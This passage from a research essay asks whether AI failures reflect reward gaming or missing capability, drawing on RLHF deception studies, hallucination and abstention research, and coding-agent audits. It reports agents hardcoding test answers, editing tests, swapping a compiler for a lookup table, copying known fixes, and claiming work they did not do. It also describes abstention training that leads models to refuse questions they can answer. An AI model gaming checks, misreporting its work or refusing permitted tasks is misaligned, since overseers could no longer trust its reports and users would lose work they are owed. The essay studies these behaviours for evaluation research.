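In the second row, the model again lacked the information to answer and the grader again lacked the information to check. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the gaming did not return. Missing information was therefore not enough to produce the gaming, and something about Llama 2 or the original prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues write elsewhere in the post that the gaming in this setting was "entirely due to" the two information problems. Their results table doesn't support that claim, but it does support their more careful point that the original finding is fragile. If the newer model made the difference, the finding may not carry over between models, and if the prompts did, it may not hold when the setup is made slightly more realistic.

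They didn't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, but the prompts in their appendix suggest a possible explanation. The prompts describe a fact checker that compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and they include an instruction to the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original model misled people. If the fact checker was also running in the second version, which the post doesn't make clear, the grader could catch that kind of bluff without reading the story. In the threshold model of the previous section, this would lower the pass rate of bluffs without changing the model's skill.

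Whether a model is gaming its reward also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues counted gaming as present when the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell. This excludes a model whose arguments earn increasing reward while it keeps guessing, although that model fits the broader definition in the first section. Wen and colleagues had required only that approval rise out of proportion to any rise in correctness. By that standard, whether the second row, where accuracy stayed flat, shows gaming depends on how much the proxy reward rose. The post warns that reward scales are not comparable between its runs, so we can't determine that increase from the original experiment.

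### The reply

The LessWrong forum version of the post (2025) includes a response from Wen and colleagues that the later conference version leaves out. They say they designed the reward models to be flawed in order to simulate flawed supervision. A person in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article, so they withheld the article from the reward model. They add that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

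The two sides also disagree about whether the deception was "unintended" by the researchers. The original paper distinguished itself from studies in which researchers plant deception through prompts, training data or rewards designed for hacking. Chandna and colleagues think it belongs with those studies, because the combination of a blind grader and an uninformed model pushes so hard towards persuasion. Wen and colleagues answer that they never prompted, demonstrated or explicitly rewarded deception of people, and that a reward that can be gamed doesn't make the gaming intended. They accept that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may draw the line in different places.

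The defence is more convincing for the grader than for the model. Some human judges do work in a hurry, and the evaluators in the study were misled even though they had the passage. But a reward model that is never given the passage is a more extreme case than a person who can skim it. Wen and colleagues point to earlier studies whose judges also lacked the full story, though Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in one of those studies had a tool for verifying quotations. A judge's lack of time also does not justify hiding nine tenths of the story from the model that has to answer. That restriction can only be defended as a limit on computing, and it makes the paper's description of its set-up as a "standard RLHF pipeline" hard to accept for the reading task.

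The critics call their own evidence "only partial" and state most of its limits. They repaired one of the three set-ups and ran no study with people, so they can't say whether evaluators would have approved more wrong answers from the repaired model. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget didn't cover the remaining combinations. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that we can learn little from the original experiment about how often, or how strongly, models act on that incentive in ordinary training.

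### Could not know, could not check

For most of the reading questions, then, the model could not work out the answer and the grader could not check it. The answer to the selection question from the first section is yes, because training reinforced arguments that a flawed reward scored highly. The answer to the ability question is no, at least for the roughly 87% of questions that the shortened story didn't settle. This puts the reading model in the same cell as the robot hand, although it lacked information more than skill.

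Wen and colleagues treat the flawed grader as the explanation. Chandna and colleagues put more weight on what the model was missing. They think Llama 2 would not have gamed the reward as much if it could have read the whole story, because being truthful would then have brought large gains. But those gains depended on the grader too. A grader without the story can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so even a fully informed model would have gained little by being right. And even if the grader had the story, a model with only a tenth of it would have produced few correct answers to reward. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems at once, so their runs can't show how much either fix would have done alone.

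Two other experiments come close to the missing runs. The first is in the appendix to the original paper, where Wen and colleagues retrained their models with the true measure of correctness as the reward, which amounts to a perfect grader. The model presumably still worked from shortened stories, although the paper never mentions the shortening. Correctness improved, and the models fooled evaluators far less often than they did after training on the proxy rewards. On the reading task, evaluators tended to say they were unsure, because nothing had rewarded the model for writing a convincing explanation. Better grading therefore seems to have removed much of the misleading even from a poorly informed model, though the comparison covers only 160 questions.

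The second experiment keeps the grader uninformed and varies what the model is told. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop in which an AI assistant advises customers who can see only the prices. The customer asks for a particular feature, and the assistant is told that the cheapest product has it, told that the product lacks it, or told nothing about it. The paper compares Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When it had been told that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

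In the shop, the assistant made false claims most of the time even when it had been given the right answer, so ignorance was clearly not necessary. False claims were somewhat more common when it lacked the answer, and Liang and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. They also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, and found that training had degraded these less than its tendency to report them. An AI judge classified the claims, and reading a feature off a list is much easier than answering a question about a long story, so these rates can't be transferred to the QuALITY models. The results do show that training of this general kind can produce the same false statement whether or not the model has the correct answer.

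Whether the QuALITY models count as deceptive depends on how deception is defined. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri helped supervise, offers two possible definitions. Under the first, a system deceives if its outputs systematically make an evaluator less accurate. Wen and colleagues measured this effect, and their models meet the definition. Under the second, a system deceives if it makes false statements that raise its reward while it has access to the correct information. The shop assistant that had been told the feature was missing meets this definition, but the QuALITY models don't on most of their questions.

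## Is a confident wrong answer ignorance or a rewarded guess?

The reading models had seen little of the story and argued for an answer anyway. Invented facts, which researchers usually call hallucinations, also combine missing knowledge with an answer given anyway, and here the two are easier to measure separately. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that early training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge and later scoring rewards the model for filling them with guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds experiments.

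### What the model cannot know

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so the model can get it right even in sentences it has never seen. But there is no pattern that gives a person's birthday, so if the text never mentions it, the model can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones.

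Nobody can count the facts that are missing from the text, but it is possible to count those that appear exactly once. Their share estimates how often the next fact will be a new one, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. (If a fifth of the butterflies in a collection are the only one of their species, about a fifth of the next catches should be new species.) Write s for the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, N for the number of examples and w for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

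error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The two middle terms are corrections that shrink as the number of possible wrong answers and the number of examples grow. With s at 20%, 364 possible wrong dates and a billion examples, they subtract about one percentage point, so the model should get at least 19% wrong if δ is zero.

In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove this by noting that a model's output can't depend on answers it never saw. We can therefore treat those answers as drawn at random after training, so no learner can guess them better than chance. The model may well remember the facts it saw once, since the proof uses them just to estimate how many it never saw. Real models often don't remember such facts reliably, which makes them hard to tell from plausible falsehoods.

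The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here is the difference between the probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and the probability the training text gives them. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ. So missing knowledge forces errors only on a model that imitates its training text, including how often the text gives an answer. People who write about birthdays mostly state them, so the model picks up a tendency to answer. Even the part of the theory about ignorance therefore assumes this tendency.

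Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts seen only once in training affects how often a model invents statements. In very simple models that predict each word from the one before, raising that share from 0 to 100% raised the share of invented statements from about 0 to about 50%. They then held the share of facts seen once fixed and fine-tuned a larger model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of its training examples ten times near the end. Invented statements fell by roughly 40%, although the model had seen no new facts. Its accuracy when prompted for a fact held steady, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slightly. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased invented statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

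### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p scores p points on average by answering and none by declining. Even a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than declining.

Now charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

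Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, or p > t. So the designer can choose any confidence threshold and work out the penalty that enforces it. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should decline. The random birthday guess now loses almost 3 points on average.

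Most tests don't penalize wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer that is fair but contains invented facts.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question twice, first plainly and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

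| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, they show about the same level of knowledge. GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7% of the questions when told to guess, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points, so it was right on about one in eleven of the questions it had been declining.

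This is the best evidence so far for a clean separation. One line in the prompt can't have changed whether the model had the fact, which is a matter of capability, but it did switch on the policy of answering anyway. An evaluator can estimate what a model knows by making it guess, then let it decline and see how many of the errors disappear. On this view, a wrong birthday has two causes, each with its own measurement and remedy, and the question "ignorance or gaming?" can be answered in percentages.

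### Knowing what one knows

The 20.8% of questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong while free to decline are harder to classify. It answered 36.8% of the questions and got fewer than half of those right. It may have had a policy of answering even at 40% confidence, or it may have been 90% confident and overestimated its accuracy. Telling a model the penalty for an error should help to distinguish these cases, because a model that judges its own chances well can then work out when to decline.

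Kalai and colleagues ran that experiment in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models responded to the incentive, generally declining to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. The natural reading is that the models overestimate their chances of being right, but they would get the same scores if training had given them a habit of answering that the prompt only partly overrides.

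A simple check recovered some of the lost points. The model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. The signs of uncertainty were detectable, but the models made poor use of them when answering only once. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the same check cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer competing on an accuracy leaderboard would reject the check, which is one way scoring can keep a model from getting better at judging its own answers.

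Training can also damage a skill a model already has. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less well, according to an OpenAI graph that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Putting sensible probabilities on four options is probably related to knowing when to say "I don't know", though the two skills are not quite the same.

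OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, defends the separation by arguing that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, but, as the post also notes, a model that knows some Māori has to determine its confidence. Models usually have partial knowledge, and saying that such a model should have declined assumes that it can judge its own confidence, which it may not be able to do.

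### Training models to decline

The penalty for errors can also be used as a training reward, so that declining to answer scores better than answering wrongly. GRPO, a training algorithm, compares answers within a group. Under binary scoring, wrong answers and "I don't know" both get zero, so GRPO never favors declining over an error, and it discourages declining whenever the group contains a correct answer. The reward clearly shaped the policy in *TruthRL* (2025). Binary scoring drove declining almost to zero early in training, while a three-level reward, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, kept it at a meaningful level.

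The same three-level reward can also teach a model to decline too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, groups that mix errors with refusals, and contain no correct answers, dominate what the model learns about declining. The model learns to decline before it has found the correct answers, and once every response in a group is a refusal, there are no differences in reward to learn from, so learning stops. This is the same lock-in as in the gridworlds, except that the model settles on an honest refusal instead of a bluff. If a tester later found that the model couldn't answer, the reward would have helped to create that gap in skill.

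Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model drifts towards refusing everything while its average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Ordinary language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, and in a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped this collapse, so the theory explains the collapse but doesn't guarantee that it will happen.

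Their analysis also shows that the training algorithm can override the designer's confidence threshold. Take a group of eight responses with seven refusals and one answer. The answer's advantage is about 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. Whether the penalty is 3 points or 9, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. An auditor who read the scoring rule with the 3-point penalty would expect a threshold of 75%, and might blame the model's self-knowledge for errors caused by the normalization.

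The proposed remedy is to take the decision to decline out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. It earns one reward for being correct and a separate score of 1 − (Y − c)² for the report, where Y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. On average, that score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. Whoever deploys the model then sets the confidence threshold below which it declines. In the experiments, this improved both accuracy and calibration, and the model answered more questions. This is a good argument that the two categories can be separated by design, because the policy on declining becomes a number that someone chooses. The model still has to learn to judge what it knows, and the confidence score rewards that judgment separately.

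Other designs tie the reward for declining more closely to the model's ability. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the basic reward for declining a question is 1 minus the model's chance of answering it correctly, as estimated from an earlier checkpoint. A model with a 30% chance would receive 0.7 for declining and average 0.3 for trying. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), when refusing an answerable question carried no penalty, needless refusals rose substantially and accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. A penalty for needless refusals reversed much of this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results when the reward for declining is moderate, particularly in larger models.

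*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether skill and incentive change independently. One of its tasks gives a reward of r for a correct answer to a school maths problem and b for "I don't know". Before training, a small Qwen model got 70.1% right when it answered, so answering should have the higher expected reward as long as b is less than about 0.7r. No run with b below that threshold ended with the model always saying "I don't know". But the threshold shifts as the model's accuracy changes during training.

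To see how much that matters, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. An unproved "yes" always earned a reward of b, and was a bluff on puzzles where the answer was no. A "no" earned r only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. They set the rewards so that honest work initially earned 5% less than bluffing. Some runs used the checker. Others used a lottery that rewarded an honest "no" at random, with the same average reward at the start, so getting better at the puzzles earned nothing extra.

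All four runs with the checker slid towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with the honest answer on 68–85% of these puzzles. All four lottery runs collapsed. Both groups started with the same incentive and the same skill, and the outcome depended on whether improvement could change the incentive in time. A defender of the separation can point to another result from the same paper. After such a collapse, a probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from the model's activations. The model therefore had the information and didn't use it, but both incentive and skill had led it to that state.

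### Did anything reward the guess?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive theory. It argues that a language model computes the next token rather than choosing between answering and declining, so incentives can shape the style of what it generates but not whether it generates. The paper seems right that the model doesn't deliberate, but wrong to conclude that incentives can't affect whether it declines. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and GPT-5-mini gave a non-answer to 63% of questions under one prompt and 1.5% under another. The incentive theory requires only that training make some strings more likely than others.

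A more serious worry is that the incentive may never have reached the model. Leaderboards don't train models, and OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations influence which models and methods developers keep, which is a kind of selection, but this falls far short of showing that a flawed reward reinforced a particular invented birthday.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested for the link in twelve versions of released open models, taken from successive stages of training. Each was asked 900 questions about law, science and medicine. On questions about obscure but real sources, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% in the final ones. The increase is partly because pretrained models rarely cite anything. In the models trained beyond pretraining,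 asking for citations raised fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7%, far more than asking for a longer answer did.

Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on the obscure sources, where the incentive to invent should be greatest, but it didn't. How much this counts against the reward theory is debatable, since a model that can't recall a source should decline to answer whether the source is obscure or imaginary.

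The timing of the rise is harder to explain by reward. Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no grader scores the answers it produces. The odds of fabrication were then about 10 times those of the pretrained models. They reached about 17 times after preference training and didn't rise further in the last stage. Models may have learned to supply citations by copying answers that had them, and a model that copies the form without knowing the sources will invent some. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because plain instruction-following could explain the same results. To settle the question, an experiment would have to change the reward during training, as *TruthRL* did for declining to answer, and then count the fake citations.

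## What happens when researchers sort real failures into the two categories?

An invented citation gives little evidence of how the model arrived at it. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs, leave much more: the finished program, its test results and often a log of every command. Researchers who study these agents should therefore have the best chance of sorting real failures into reward gaming and capability errors.

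### Heuristics and hardcoded answers

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave agents 154 hard programming contest problems and made it easy to cheat. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases with the expected answers and a script that ran the tests. It could read and change all of these. The researchers also held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

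The researchers counted a solution as legitimate if it made a real attempt at the problem, whether or not it worked. They counted it as reward hacking if it wrote expected answers into the program (hardcoding), read them from the test file or tampered with the tests. They placed heuristic solutions between these two categories. Such solutions have some structure and may get many test cases right, but don't solve the problem in general. AI judges and automatic checks flagged suspicious solutions, and a person then reviewed them.

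| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed or deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Hardcoded, on nine problems with faulty tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

All rows but the last cover the 145 problems the researchers call unambiguous. Heuristics were ten times as common as hardcoding in Claude Code's work, so any verdict on this agent depends on whether heuristics count as reward gaming or capability error.

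One of Claude Code's heuristic programs tries every possible arrangement when the input size is 3 or less and prints 0 for anything larger. In code comments, the agent gave two reasons for this, that brute force is infeasible for larger inputs and that most test cases with large inputs "likely have answer 0". The first reason reflects the limit of the agent's skill, since contest problems have workable solutions and it hadn't found one here. The second is a guess about what the grader will accept.

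Gabor and colleagues class heuristics as misaligned behaviour but grant that one might see a heuristic as a "best effort" by an agent that can't solve the problem. Their instructions to the AI judge are more lenient and describe heuristics as "potentially legitimate shortcuts". GPT-5, acting as the judge, classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking. Counting heuristics too raises the figure to 25.3%.

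Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic programs, 24 failed the visible tests, so they can't be reward gaming in the sense of behaviour that scores well. Training may still have rewarded the same habit on easier problems. The AI judge saw only the problem and the program, not what the agent told its user. The zero-printing program, for example, is an honest attempt if the agent warned the user about it and a bluff otherwise.

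Held-out tests are a common check for gaming, but here they misclassified cases in both directions. The idea is that a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones was probably fitted to the visible ones. Fourteen programs across the 154 problems did this. Seven were reward hacking and three were heuristics, but the other four were honest. Three of those used a correct method that was too slow for a large hidden case, and one missed an edge case. The hidden tests also failed to catch three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed every test because the contest's test cases happened to suit them. They missed some hardcoding too, because Claude Code sometimes wrote in only a few of the expected answers and then failed the visible tests, which looks like an honest failure from the scores alone.

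AI judges that read the code did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. But the test programs, which came from Codex and Claude Code, included only 12 confirmed cases. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with AI judges on larger codebases.

The nine remaining problems had tests that rejected valid answers or required invalid ones. One problem can be solved with any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For the first sample input, any positive whole number paired with 1 is correct, but the tests accept only 20250126 and 1. Even a skilled solver could not know from the problem statement to choose that pair. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145.

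These cases are hard to call capability errors, because a better programmer would fail the same tests. It is also debatable whether they are gaming. Gabor and colleagues accept that one could reasonably see a hardcoded answer in an otherwise correct program as benign, since the program still solves the problem as stated. They are stricter about another case, in which the problem required positive numbers but the tests expected an answer containing 0. GPT-5 noted the mismatch in a comment and added a special case that returned the wrong answer. Knowingly making the program worse to pass the tests is gaming, and it shows no obvious lack of skill.

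All of these rates come from models released by late 2025. Among Anthropic's reasoning models in the study, reward hacking fell as ability rose, though Gabor and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had just moved to problems harder than the ones they tested. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

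### A gap with more than one cause

*SpecBench*, the benchmark in which weak and strong models alike did well on visible tests, replaces labels with a subtraction. Researchers at the company Weco AI gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The researchers then compute

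gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The specification requires every combination in the held-out tests, so a program that meets it has a gap of zero. A positive gap therefore means only that the program falls short of the specification. The researchers conclude that it reflects an agent gaming the tests, but an agent that did its best and couldn't get the features to work together would produce the same gap.

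The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps fits this second explanation at least as well as the first. So does the finding that large gaps grow with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Longer programs are harder to build, but their grading is also weaker. Programs in the longest group have about nine times as much code as those in the shortest, yet both groups average just over 50 visible tests. So we can't tell from the effect of size whether agents lacked skill or had more room to get away with poor work.

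Reading the programs helps more. The most common failure was what the researchers call feature isolation, while deliberate exploits were rare. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, with no shared record of which columns existed. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this arises naturally when an agent works through feature-level checks and was not deliberate reward hacking.

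They also added tests that combine features to the visible set, while keeping the held-out set the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers infer that better tests help when an agent has an ability that the existing tests don't require, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard. Changing the grader is a more informative way to sort failures than measuring the gap alone, because it checks whether the agent already had the skill. By this standard, the original database failures were mostly due to the grader, and the compiler failures were mostly not.

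The most blatant exploit in the study is clearly gaming, but it is hard to classify as gaming alone because a lack of skill also contributed to it. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex wrote a real one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its new "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored output, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure keeps whichever version scores best on the visible tests, so it kept the table. This is selection by a flawed score, and it happened visibly, during the task instead of during training. But the table won partly because the real compiler had stalled at 53%. It would have had no advantage over a compiler that passed every test.

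Some gaps have neither cause. Claude Opus 4.6 built a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, using an established test suite and without any contact with SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, so this proxy left out part of a compiler's job. The researchers count this as reward hacking as well, but it is hard to identify any gaming here. Lack of capability also seems an unlikely cause, since a system that can build a working C compiler could presumably learn to count arguments.

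A gap of zero isn't reassuring either, because a compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and gets the same gap as one that passes both. The measure is useful as a warning that visible scores overstate quality, which is the main thing a software team needs to know, but it can't be used to tell reward gaming from capability error.

### Copying answers that the model could have worked out

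A cleaner way to separate gaming from inability is to take the shortcut away and see what the system can still do. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), an audit that the coding-tool company Cursor published in June 2026, took this approach with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. An agent has to write a change to the code, and hidden tests grade it. Because the projects' own programmers have already made these changes, the answers are often on the public web or in the project's stored history.

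Jain had an AI auditor read all 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without showing it which runs had passed. The auditor found that for 63% of its successful solutions, the model retrieved the existing fix instead of deriving one. When Jain removed the project history, restricted internet access and reran the benchmark, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

A score of 87.1% means the model passed about 637 tasks and failed 94. If it copied 63% of the tasks it passed, it copied about 401 and solved about 236 by itself. With the sources sealed, it solved about 534. If it had copied only when it couldn't do the task, it would have solved just those 236, a score of about 32%.

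We can also calculate a minimum for the overlap. Even if the model again solved all 236 tasks it had solved on its own, and also solved all 94 it had failed, the other 204 successes must have come from tasks where it had previously copied. So it could do at least half of the tasks on which it had cheated. If it solved the same 236 tasks and failed the same 94, the figure is 298 out of 401, or about three-quarters.

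A more direct count falls between these two figures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub, a code-hosting site, on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or 68%. The paper also cites another team's comparison, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. If Opus 4.8 behaved similarly, few of its 94 failures became successes, and three-quarters is closer to the truth than half.

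This is the best evidence that reward gaming can occur without a capability error. On most of the tasks where these models took the answer, they were able to produce one themselves, so they were not making up for missing skill. The researchers compared the same model on the same tasks with and without the shortcut, so the result does not depend on guessing what was going on inside the model.

The remaining third are not necessarily capability errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. In one of them, the instructions show a line that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two. An agent that follows the instructions will fail, though it would pass if it copied the original fix. Some of the 14-point drop therefore probably reflects correct work that the grader rejected.

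Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and the best system solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 without web access. That system used Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, so its score doesn't show what Opus 4.8 could do. But its runs are another small example of unnecessary shortcuts. When the network was open, Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 runs. It failed only four tasks when the network was closed, so at least 21 of those downloads were for tasks it could solve without them.

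ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) describes an audit by Datacurve in which about 25% of the passes reviewed from Claude Opus 4.6 had copied the fix from the project's history. In Jain's tests, closing the sources lowered the same model's score by less than one point. The two audits used different set-ups, but together they suggest that Opus 4.6 needed hardly any of the answers it copied. By contrast, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in Jain's study. Cursor promotes a private benchmark as an alternative to public ones, so it has an interest in showing that public ones leak, but this result also reflects badly on its own model.

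The strongest objection concerns what "could have solved" means. Sealing the web doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and Dan and colleagues point out that the public fixes are older than the models they tested, so some of the successes under sealed conditions may reproduce code from the training data. Success in a sealed run also shows only that the model could reach an answer when it had to, not that it would have reached one from the point in the original run where it started looking for a copy.

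The audit also leaves the selection question open, although the experiment answers the ability question well. A programmer assigned a bug might sensibly check whether someone has already fixed it, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow this. We would need to know that training had rewarded the copying before calling it a product of flawed rewards.

### Shortcuts that begin when honest work stalls

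Other evidence, though, suggests that the two categories overlap. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models on 20 tasks from three large software projects, in an environment designed so that no answer could leak. Nearly all the models searched for one anyway, typically after first trying to solve the task honestly and getting stuck. Searches were rare on the easier tasks, and more models searched on the harder ones. Gui interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer did leak. That would explain why they searched when there was nothing to find, but the study didn't examine or alter the models' training.

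If Gui is right, these searches have both causes, because training instilled the habit and the models fell back on it when they had no other approach to try. The sample is small, and Gui measures difficulty by how much a model's results vary between attempts, which identifies tasks at the edge of a model's ability more than tasks that are simply hard. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if models bluff when they lack the skill to complete a task.

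Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost none of this behaviour in Gui's study, but Jain's auditor found it looking up the fix online in 57% of runs. Gui blocked the network, allowed the models only to read and plan, and did not count routine browsing of a project's history as cheating. Jain also notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. So how often a model games a task, and whether it does so out of need, can depend on the set-up as much as on the model.

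Measuring a model's internal activity may not show whether a failure was cheating or an honest error. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. In three open models, this signal rose as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible coding tasks it rose over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but reducing it further made the agent misread failing tests as passing. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so it could not sort that model's failures into the two categories.

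### Asking the agent what it did

In many failures, the agent does part of the job and reports the whole job done, without using any exploit. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. These agents can easily open a file, so it's hard to explain the omissions as a lack of skill, although keeping track of a long job is also a skill.

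The omissions in Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research are harder to sort. They occurred mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous functions so that a user could interrupt its work. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the work and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the leftover code as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility.

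When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had carried out the conversion, it answered that it hadn't. After being told explicitly to remove the old versions, it again did only part of the work without mentioning this. Greenblatt suspects that training had punished failing tests and changes to existing tests, both of which a full conversion might require. But the essay describes the episode as a mixture of alignment and capability problems.

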